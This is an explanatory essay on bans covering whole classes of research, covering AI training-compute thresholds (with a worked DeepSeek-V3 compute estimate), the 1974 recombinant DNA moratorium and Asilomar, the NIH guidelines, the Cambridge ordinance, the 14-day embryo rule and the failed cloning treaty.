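# Bans on Whole Classes of Research, from Recombinant DNA to the Training of Large AI Models

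## What banning a class of research means

A class-level ban is a rule that forbids every project of a defined kind, regardless of its individual merits. Science more often uses project-level review, in which a committee or agency looks at each experiment separately and may approve, change or refuse it. Since the 1970s, though, scientists and governments have several times stopped a whole kind of work, beginning with certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and later including human cloning and experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed doing the same to the training of large AI models.

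Suppose a virologist wants to change one surface protein of a bird influenza virus to see whether the altered virus enters human airway cells more easily. Under project-level review, she sends her plan to a committee, which asks what containment her laboratory has and whether a weakened strain that cannot cause disease would answer the same question. She agrees to use the weakened strain, and the committee lets her start. Now suppose the government has instead banned all experiments that alter which species a bird influenza virus can infect. Her experiment fits that description, so she may not do it, even with the weakened strain and however valuable the answer would be. A colleague who plans the same change to a bird coronavirus can go ahead, because the ban covers only influenza.

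A ban therefore puts nearly all the judgment into a definition written in advance. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan doubted that anyone could foresee the uses of a new technology well enough to write that definition, and offered case-by-case review as the alternative.

A class-level ban is a moratorium, or pause, if it is intended to end at a date or when stated conditions hold. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson 2016) compares twelve moratoria, including ones on whaling, nuclear tests and fetal research. According to the paper, a moratorium needs a scope (which activities stop), a set of actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and termination conditions, which can be a date, an outside event or a vote. Some people use the word more loosely, Cook-Deegan remarked, to mean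 "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

### Wrong acts and dangerous acts

People want to forbid research either because it is wrong in itself or because it is dangerous. Experimenting on people without their consent, for example, is wrong even if nobody comes to harm. In New Humanist's *Should research ever be banned*, the law professor Henry Greely gives scientists a rule for each case. They should do nothing to people without their consent, and they should avoid work whose potential for harm is very high compared with its benefits.

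Only a ban based on danger can end because safety has improved. Such a ban assumes that the work is too likely to cause serious harm under present precautions, and better containment or new evidence can overturn that assumption. Someone who believes that destroying a human embryo is wrong has no reason to reconsider when laboratories do it with fewer accidents. Ethical bans end for other reasons, such as a shift in opinion or power, or the discovery of an alternative to the forbidden act. Herzog and Parson give the example of fetal research, where the discovery of stem cells from sources other than embryos eased the dispute somewhat.

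The reason for a moratorium also determines what has to happen while it lasts. A moratorium based on risk is only a first step, because somebody must then assess the danger and write controls, and it must allow the research this requires. If the objection is ethical, assessing the danger may not settle the dispute. The scientific committee that advises on whaling repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risking their extinction. Opponents of whaling, most of whom objected on principle, responded by criticizing the committee's methods.

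The stated reason for a ban is not always the real one, so it helps to ask what finding would persuade its supporters to lift it. The answer may not settle the matter, because a person may care only about risk and still demand more certainty than any assessment can supply. Herzog and Parson think this position can be impossible to tell apart from opposition on principle.

### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

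In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree among themselves to stop, and only persuasion and reputation hold them to it. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and a joint pause addresses this by holding everyone back together. Herzog and Parson add that scientists who think the fear is overblown may join anyway, for the less noble reason that they want to keep outsiders from imposing something worse.

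A funding ban withholds public money from a class of research but leaves privately funded work lawful. US regulations once allowed federal money for research on in vitro fertilization only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board ceased to exist in 1980 and no health secretary appointed another, so the review requirement became, in effect, a ban on federal funding. The research continued in private clinics. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded, as Cook-Deegan recounts, that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan also found that, with one possible exception, the people subject to the federal bans had complied with them.

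A criminal ban covers everyone in the country, whoever funds their work, but it is hard to change. By the mid-1990s Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had all ruled out germ-line changes, which are genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Germany made them a crime. The UK's licensing authority for embryo research had no power to license them. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals for them. Cook-Deegan pointed out that the American committee needed only to announce a change of policy to allow a single exception, whereas the German parliament would have had to amend a statute.

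A researcher can still move abroad. A treaty leaves fewer places to go, because each state that joins agrees to apply the ban at home. On paper, it is the strongest of the four instruments, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because states have to agree on the definition and need a way to verify that the others are keeping the ban. A ban's legal force also does not always match its effect. Herzog and Parson noted that, as of 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on test explosions with no treaty in force.

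### Drawing the class

Whatever the instrument, someone has to write down what falls under it, and there are three main ways to do so.

The simplest way to define a banned class is to list techniques or materials. A laboratory knows which tools it is using, so it knows whether the rule applies. But a technique is only loosely tied to the harm. In 1995 Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a way for women with diseased mitochondria to have healthy children. Mitochondria are small structures inside the cell that carry a few genes of their own, and a child gets them only from the mother. A doctor would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria and no nucleus of its own. Any daughter would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so this is an inherited genetic change. Cook-Deegan judged the procedure very likely a crime in Germany, although the law's drafters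 had probably never imagined it and he could not name anyone the law would protect. The American committee refused to consider germ-line work, but its authority was over recombinant DNA. The procedure uses none, so the refusal did not cover it.

Drafters sometimes deliberately make a ban broader than the act people want to prevent, to create a buffer around it. In *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning to Ensure Effective Control*, Capron wanted to halt all production of cloned human embryos, including those for laboratory study. He argued that if any laboratory is free to make them, somebody will try to bring one to birth.

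A class of research can also be defined by its expected outcome, for instance as any experiment that "could make a pathogen more transmissible". This definition is closely tied to the harm and covers techniques that nobody has invented yet. But someone has to predict the result before the experiment is done, and the person best placed to do that is usually the one who wants to run it. Read broadly, "could" covers much of ordinary virology, since viruses mutate whenever a laboratory grows them, while a strict reading covers little beyond experiments that researchers expect to have that result. Both readings miss unexpected results. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a modified mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Definitions by purpose are no easier to apply. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering,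 the deliberate alteration of the global climate. Some would stop research aimed at a usable capability while permitting other research, but the proposals gave little guidance on telling the two apart.

The third way is to set a threshold for a measurable quantity. A few of the climate proposals did this with the scale of an experiment. For AI the usual quantity is training compute, the total computation used to make a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider it practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the computers, can check it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes its popularity in law to how easily it identifies possibly dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

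Compute is still only a proxy for danger, so a compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act gives 10^23 operations as a guide, not an absolute cutoff, for when a model counts as "general-purpose". Weather-forecasting and transcription models can exceed that number. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, they stay outside the class only because of a second test, which is whether the model can do a broad range of tasks. A compute threshold also misses small models with a dangerous specialty, and it misses more over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

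Researchers disagree about whether a proxy like this can be the basis for a ban. Heim and Koessler would use it mainly as a first filter, then use closer tests of the model to decide what the developer must do. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would let it trigger a pause directly, because tests for dangerous abilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought to look for.

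### Measuring a training run

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train a language model on text, which they cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. The computer predicts the next token in the text, compares its prediction with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this on a huge scale. The main stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers train the existing model further, for example on sample answers or by rewarding good responses. Inference means using the finished model to produce output, which does not change the parameters. A ban on training alone would therefore still let people use all existing models.

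The unit of measurement is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A FLOP count measures the total work done and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

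For language models there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 covers one forward and one backward pass through the model, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four in the backward pass, when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters.

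DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, makes a convenient example because DeepSeek (2024), the company behind it, published the figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it consists largely of many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so that 37 billion parameters are at work on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Hence:

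6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A single A100 at top speed would need more than 300 years.

Setting N to all 671 billion parameters gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times the estimate based on the 37 billion active parameters. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act do state the formula with total parameters, but for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Their more general method counts the operations in each pass, which for DeepSeek-V3 supports using the 37 billion. The guidelines also allow an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. A total of 3.3 × 10^24 would require each chip to average about 340 trillion operations per second, which is believable for a chip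 a generation newer than the A100.

| Threshold | DeepSeek-V3's compute in comparison | Use of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 times the threshold | A ban set here would have forbidden the training run |
| 10^25 FLOP | About a third | EU AI Act: the law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 FLOP | About a thirtieth | US executive order of 2023, since revoked: the developer had to report to the government |

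Neither the European nor the American threshold forbids anything. Even if they did, DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below both. DeepSeek reported results for it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading closed models of the time. Those are the company's own tests, but they suggest that a ban on training above 10^25 operations would still have allowed models comparable to the leading ones in 2024.

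Even a numerical limit on training compute needs rules about which computation to count. The European Commission includes post-training. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, arguing that it usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training and that developers repeat it many times on the same model. The choice hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. But those shares describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

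Distillation, in which developers use one model to train another, leaves a wider gap in a compute threshold. DeepSeek used it to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of its R1 models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the parent model does not count towards the new model's total. Developers may also report estimates within 30% of the true figure. That margin is harmless for a model at a third of the threshold, but a developer whose model is just above the threshold could in good faith report a figure just below it.

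## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from different sources in a test tube, including DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumor genes. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected before Berg had published the method. Biologists commonly grow DNA in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. If Berg's molecules got into *E. coli* cultures, a laboratory worker might end up carrying bacteria with tumor genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the molecules into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces much of the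 fear and excitement to experiments by Berg's graduate students Janet Mertz and John Morrow, who abandoned some of them.

Others kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had built a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) carrying genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. They put it into *E. coli*, and the resistance genes worked there. That June, a majority of the biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned the Academy's president in a letter that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend action if necessary, but did not ask for a halt to the research. The Academy gave the task to Berg.

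### What the Berg letter asked

Berg's committee had eleven members, including Cohen and Boyer. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment voluntarily:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they do not already carry, or that combine resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
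- **Type 2:** linking DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For DNA from animals rather than animal viruses, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses. Morrow, Cohen, Boyer and others had already put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the letter allowed another laboratory to do the same with fly DNA after careful thought. The letter was therefore narrower than a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which is how people often describe it.

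The halt had no end date and was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew when to expect a review. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay, or possibly end, some worthwhile experiments.

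### Asilomar replaces the halt with containment

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that although worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting, most participants were excited about doing the research. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume.

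Their solution was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four levels:

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria |
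| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals or most animal viruses into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Adding antibiotic resistance to the more virulent human pathogens |

The new idea was biological containment, which uses weakened microbes that die if they escape the laboratory. Physical containment uses barriers such as air locks and safety cabinets to keep microbes inside. Participants thought biological containment could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but in February 1975 the weakened strains were still under development. Researchers who wanted to put random fragments of mammalian DNA into bacteria therefore had to keep waiting, even though the moratorium was formally over. Nearly two years later, NIH had certified only one weakened strain,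 for use with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus.

Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits because no available precautions seemed good enough: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of culture with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products. The Berg letter had already stopped the cloning of toxin genes. It had also stopped work with animal viruses and antibiotic resistance, but most of that work could now go ahead under containment.

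### The NIH Guidelines and how they loosened

NIH issued its own guidelines on June 23, 1976, and acknowledged in its announcement that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH 1976). The guidelines assigned every permitted experiment a physical containment level, from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (the most isolated laboratories), and a biological containment level. For work in *E. coli*, the biological levels ran from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain K-12, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3, animal tests had to confirm this.

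Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six classes of forbidden experiment:

1. Using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or from cancer viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk.
2. Deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom.
3. Making recombinants from plant pathogens that were likely to be more virulent or to infect more species.
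4. Releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.
5. Giving a microbe drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise a drug's use in medicine or agriculture.
6. Growing more than 10 liters of a recombinant known to make a harmful product, unless the NIH advisory committee made an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

The list defines classes of research in all three ways, by technique (cloning a toxin gene), by predicted outcome ("likely to be more virulent"), and by threshold (10 liters). Singer conceded that a P4 laboratory working with weakened bacteria might well keep the forbidden organisms from escaping. NIH banned them anyway because the consequences of an escape would be so bad.

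Researchers had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but most chose to comply, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, including proposals for a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but none reached the floor of either house.

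The case for relaxing the rules rested mainly on evidence about K-12, the strain that laboratories used in about 80% of the work. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH revised the guidelines, lowering the required containment for most experiments, exempting the least hazardous entirely, and creating a procedure for further changes. It lowered containment twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12.

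Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, credits part of the scientific support for these changes to risk experiments that NIH funded. However, although the Berg letter had asked for a program of such experiments in 1974, NIH published its plan for one only in 1979, after the first major relaxation. The 1978 revision therefore relied heavily on expert judgment about one well-studied bacterium. That judgment was a good reason to relax the rules for K-12, but it provided much less evidence about DNA from dangerous pathogens.

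By 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but he and Allan Campbell still wanted to keep the list of forbidden experiments. The NIH committee first drafted a version that replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or spreading drug resistance. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a different version, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. NIH adopted this version in April, by which time review of individual projects had replaced most of what was left of the ban.

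### Cambridge decides for itself

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard and warned that something like a Frankenstein could crawl out of the laboratory. Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, which it later extended by three months.

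The moratorium did not affect the recombinant DNA research already under way at Harvard and MIT, which NIH had placed in lower risk categories. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by a Boston group, argued that this was backwards. NIH had based its categories partly on an untested distinction between "higher" and "lower" organisms, and if NIH was wrong, the supposedly safe experiments were the ones with the fewest barriers around them. The paper called for a halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, whether in universities, companies or the military.

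The council gave the question to a board of residents, including a nurse, a physician, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci still wanted a ban but voted for the ordinance when the ban failed. The ordinance passed 9 to 0 on February 7, 1977.

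The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) was in some ways stricter than the federal rules. It banned any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with an EK2 strain. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory. If NIH later lowered the containment required for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge could not use the lower level until a city committee approved it. The ordinance also covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those of private companies.

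These rules did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies have permits for biological research in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks established oversight attracted companies such as Biogen. He is not a neutral judge, and being near Harvard and MIT must have helped a great deal, but the city's experience is at least evidence that strict local rules don't necessarily ruin an industry.

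### Why the halt was easy to keep

The National Library of Medicine says the 1974 moratorium was "universally observed" despite protests from many scientists. Berg's committee had proposed no inspections, so this can only mean that no violations are known. The moratorium still counts as a success for a voluntary measure, because it ended with an agreement rather than a scandal.

The moratorium was also an easy test, because it lasted seven months, covered two types of experiment and left researchers plenty of other things to do. According to the Berg letter, only "several groups" were planning such work in 1974, and some of the people with the most to lose had signed the letter. By 1983, when Talbot was writing, thousands of laboratories used the technique. The later guidelines were also easier to enforce, because NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money.

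Stanford had a commercial interest in the outcome, although the usual account says that nobody did. Before the Asilomar conference, it had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. One of the organizers, who had no part in the invention, found out and kept quiet, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). If the news had come out, people might have concluded that the scientists wanted safety rules of any kind just so that the moratorium would end and the patent could make money. The patent gave Stanford a reason to want a short moratorium, but not a reason to break it.

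There was no recombinant DNA industry in 1974. The Asilomar participants noted that the technique had no practical application yet. By contrast, some of the AI companies that faced a similar appeal in a 2023 open letter already had paying customers. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that living things made by genetic engineering could be patented, and by 1983 companies were exploring uses from drugs to mining. A voluntary halt would probably have been much harder to obtain by then.

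### Exaggerated fears and missing subjects

Johnson reported that by 1982 many people thought scientists had exaggerated the risks. Talbot pointed to ten years of experiments and millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. That is strong evidence about ordinary experiments but weaker evidence about the forbidden ones, because few people would have been doing them. It also does not show that the moratorium was a mistake, because nobody had the data in 1974. The Asilomar participants expected that many hazards might turn out smaller than they feared, and seven months was a short time to wait to find out. The criticism is stronger against the 1976 guidelines, which regulators considered unnecessarily restrictive by 1978.

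Caution also had a less obvious drawback. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for private companies, recalls that residents took the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not accept limits on harmless work.

Other critics think the scientists considered too few dangers. The *Summary Statement* deals with accidents, and its safeguards, such as air locks, would not stop a government that wanted to make a weapon. Susan Wright, a historian of the period, argues in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* that NIH had already decided on voluntary safety controls and that the conference's purpose was to support this decision. On her account, Berg and the other organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, a campaign group, but the historian Matthew Cobb also considers the omission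 of biological weapons deliberate. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people agree in four days, but it also left no body responsible for the question of weapons. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it said the 1972 international convention already covered this.

The organizers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, "The Spirit of Asilomar", did not repeat this omission. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar, including social scientists, artists and regulators. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons and AI among the meeting's topics.

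Historians and social scientists used the anniversary to ask who should make such decisions, and they did not share the traditional admiration for the 1975 Asilomar conference. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the conference as a kind of performance, in which scientists took responsibility by discussing it in front of witnesses. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) is the most critical. He thinks the specific rules matter less than the example of scientists governing themselves, which won them autonomy in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust".

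Events in Cambridge partly support Hurlbut's view, since residents were demanding a say little more than a year after Asilomar. But when they got one, the board of laypeople approved much the same rules as the scientists had. The city committee that enforces those rules still exists.

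## Bans on human cloning, embryo research and heritable gene editing

Evidence about bacteria eventually settled much of the dispute over recombinant DNA. Disputes over human embryo research are harder to settle with evidence, because no experiment can show whether an embryo has the moral standing of a person from fertilization, as some people believe, or is a cluster of cells without feelings or interests. Britain settled the question for several decades by allowing research on embryos only up to 14 days after fertilization.

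### The 14-day limit

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, the members were divided at first but soon agreed that doctors could not improve IVF without research on embryos. Their 1984 report proposed allowing research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilization. A US government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but Congress never made it law.

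The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. The primitive streak, a band of cells that the European Institute of Bioethics describes as a precursor of the brain and spinal cord, appears at about that time. Day 14 is also roughly the last point at which one embryo can split into twins. Warnock preferred counting days to looking for the streak because "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily, but the same biology could have supported a limit a day or two earlier or later.

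According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Parliament chose in 1990 to permit embryo research for a few purposes rather than prohibit it entirely. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act bans anyone from keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, which the law presumes happens by the end of day 14 at the latest. This ban covers the whole class of research and carries criminal penalties, while a licensing authority judges projects on earlier embryos one by one.

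The 14-day limit on growing human embryos was a compromise that satisfied neither those who wanted no embryo research nor those who wanted no limit. It was easier to accept because it barely restricted researchers, who for decades could not keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work without setting a new limit. It asked national bodies to consult the public, and said that committees could consider individual proposals where the public and the law allowed it.

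That change replaced a class-level ban in the guidelines with project-level review, but national laws stayed as they were. The British licensing authority has recommended a limit of 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope that studying the third and fourth weeks of development will lead to new treatments. Opponents can fairly reply that a limit does little if people want to move it as soon as it stops an experiment. But the rule was always a compromise, and it gave British researchers a stable law for decades.

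### After Dolly

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult. They had removed the nuclei from sheep eggs, fused each egg with an udder cell from a six-year-old ewe, and placed the resulting embryos in other ewes. They fused 277 eggs this way and got one live lamb.

The same method could in principle produce a cloned human embryo. Placing that embryo in a womb to make a baby would be reproductive cloning, while taking cells from it for study or treatment would be research cloning, which supporters often call therapeutic cloning. Nearly every government wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning, and their first responses to Dolly already differed in what they covered.

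Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, asked privately funded scientists to stop, and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report. The commission concluded that trying to create a child by cloning would be unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it was unsafe, and recommended a law that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress did not pass one. The House later voted twice to ban both kinds of cloning, but the Senate did not agree.

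In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being". It lets each country define "human being", including whether the term covers embryos. Only countries that had signed the Council's wider convention on biomedicine could join. Germany stayed out largely because it thought the convention gave embryos too little protection, while the United Kingdom objected that the convention banned creating embryos for research.

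Britain had relied on the 1990 Act, which required a license to create an embryo, to control reproductive cloning. But the Act described an embryo in terms of fertilization, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court therefore ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, which left human cloning unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilization. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos after all. The new law banned only the transfer to a womb, so research cloning could still be licensed, and in 2004 the licensing authority approved a project in Newcastle.

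### Why there is no cloning treaty

France and Germany proposed a worldwide convention in 2001. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) records the official agenda item as an "international convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings". The proposal failed even though its aim was narrow and had very wide support.

The United States, Costa Rica and many mainly Catholic countries wanted the treaty to prohibit research cloning too. People who believe that an embryo is a human life may think a ban on reproductive cloning alone is worse than no treaty, because it allows laboratories to create cloned embryos and then requires that none of them survive. Capron's practical argument for a buffer around reproductive cloning also supported the wider ban. That ban would have required Britain, China, Japan and others to outlaw research that they permitted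 and hoped to lead. As a compromise, Belgium proposed a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide about research cloning. Supporters of the full ban rejected this, probably in part because their best chance of banning research cloning was to keep it in the same treaty as the popular ban on reproductive cloning.

In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of human cloning. After three years of failing to reach a binding agreement, the committee settled for a declaration, by 71 votes to 35 with 43 abstentions, according to Mayor's *UN committee approves declaration on human cloning* (2005). The General Assembly adopted it on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), so fewer than half of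 the 191 members voted for it.

The declaration calls on states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments that object to all cloning can read this as saying that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, while those that permit research cloning can read it as covering only cloning that violates dignity, which they can say their own research does not. The declaration is not legally binding. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reports that the British health secretary, John Reid, said it would make no difference to stem cell research in the UK, while President Bush welcomed the vote and looked forward to a full ban at home. No such ban was enacted during his presidency.

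### Repugnance, dignity and safety

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, made the best-known case against reproductive cloning in his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance". Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument. But he thought that in the most serious cases, such as incest or cannibalism, people correctly sense a wrong they cannot fully explain, and that anyone who demands a complete explanation has lost some of that moral sense.

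He also argued that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of the original, because the parents would already know how that person had turned out. Cloning would, in his view, make having a child more like manufacturing one, since parents would choose all of the child's genes in advance instead of accepting whoever comes. The first attempts would also be experiments on a child who could not consent to them.

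John Harris, a British philosopher, replied in "Goodbye Dolly?" the same year that people have felt equally strong disgust at things that were not wrong, including interracial marriages, so disgust needs a reason to support it. He did not find that reason in dignity, since identical twins share all their genes and nobody thinks their existence insults anyone's dignity. A clone would resemble its original less than one twin resembles the other, because it would usually get its mitochondria from a different egg and would grow up in a different time. To the objection that cloning treats the child as a means, Harris replied that people have always had children for mixed motives, such as wanting an heir or a companion for an older child.

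John Robertson, an American law professor, based his argument on the freedom to have children. For a man who produces no sperm, cloning might be the only way to have a genetically related child, and Robertson thought the state needed evidence of serious harm before taking that option away. He doubted that being cloned could count as a harm to the child, who would not otherwise have existed. He would have regulated cloning and allowed it only for couples with no good alternative.

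The argument about the child's existence is not enough on its own, because it would also excuse a doctor who used a method known to cause severe disease, as long as life with the disease was still worth living. But Harris and Robertson are more convincing than Kass about repugnance. Kass objected to IVF in the early 1970s, before it became ordinary medicine, and a sense of wrongness that fades with familiarity is weak evidence for a permanent ban. His worry about parents' expectations is more substantial, but it also applies to many children who are not clones.

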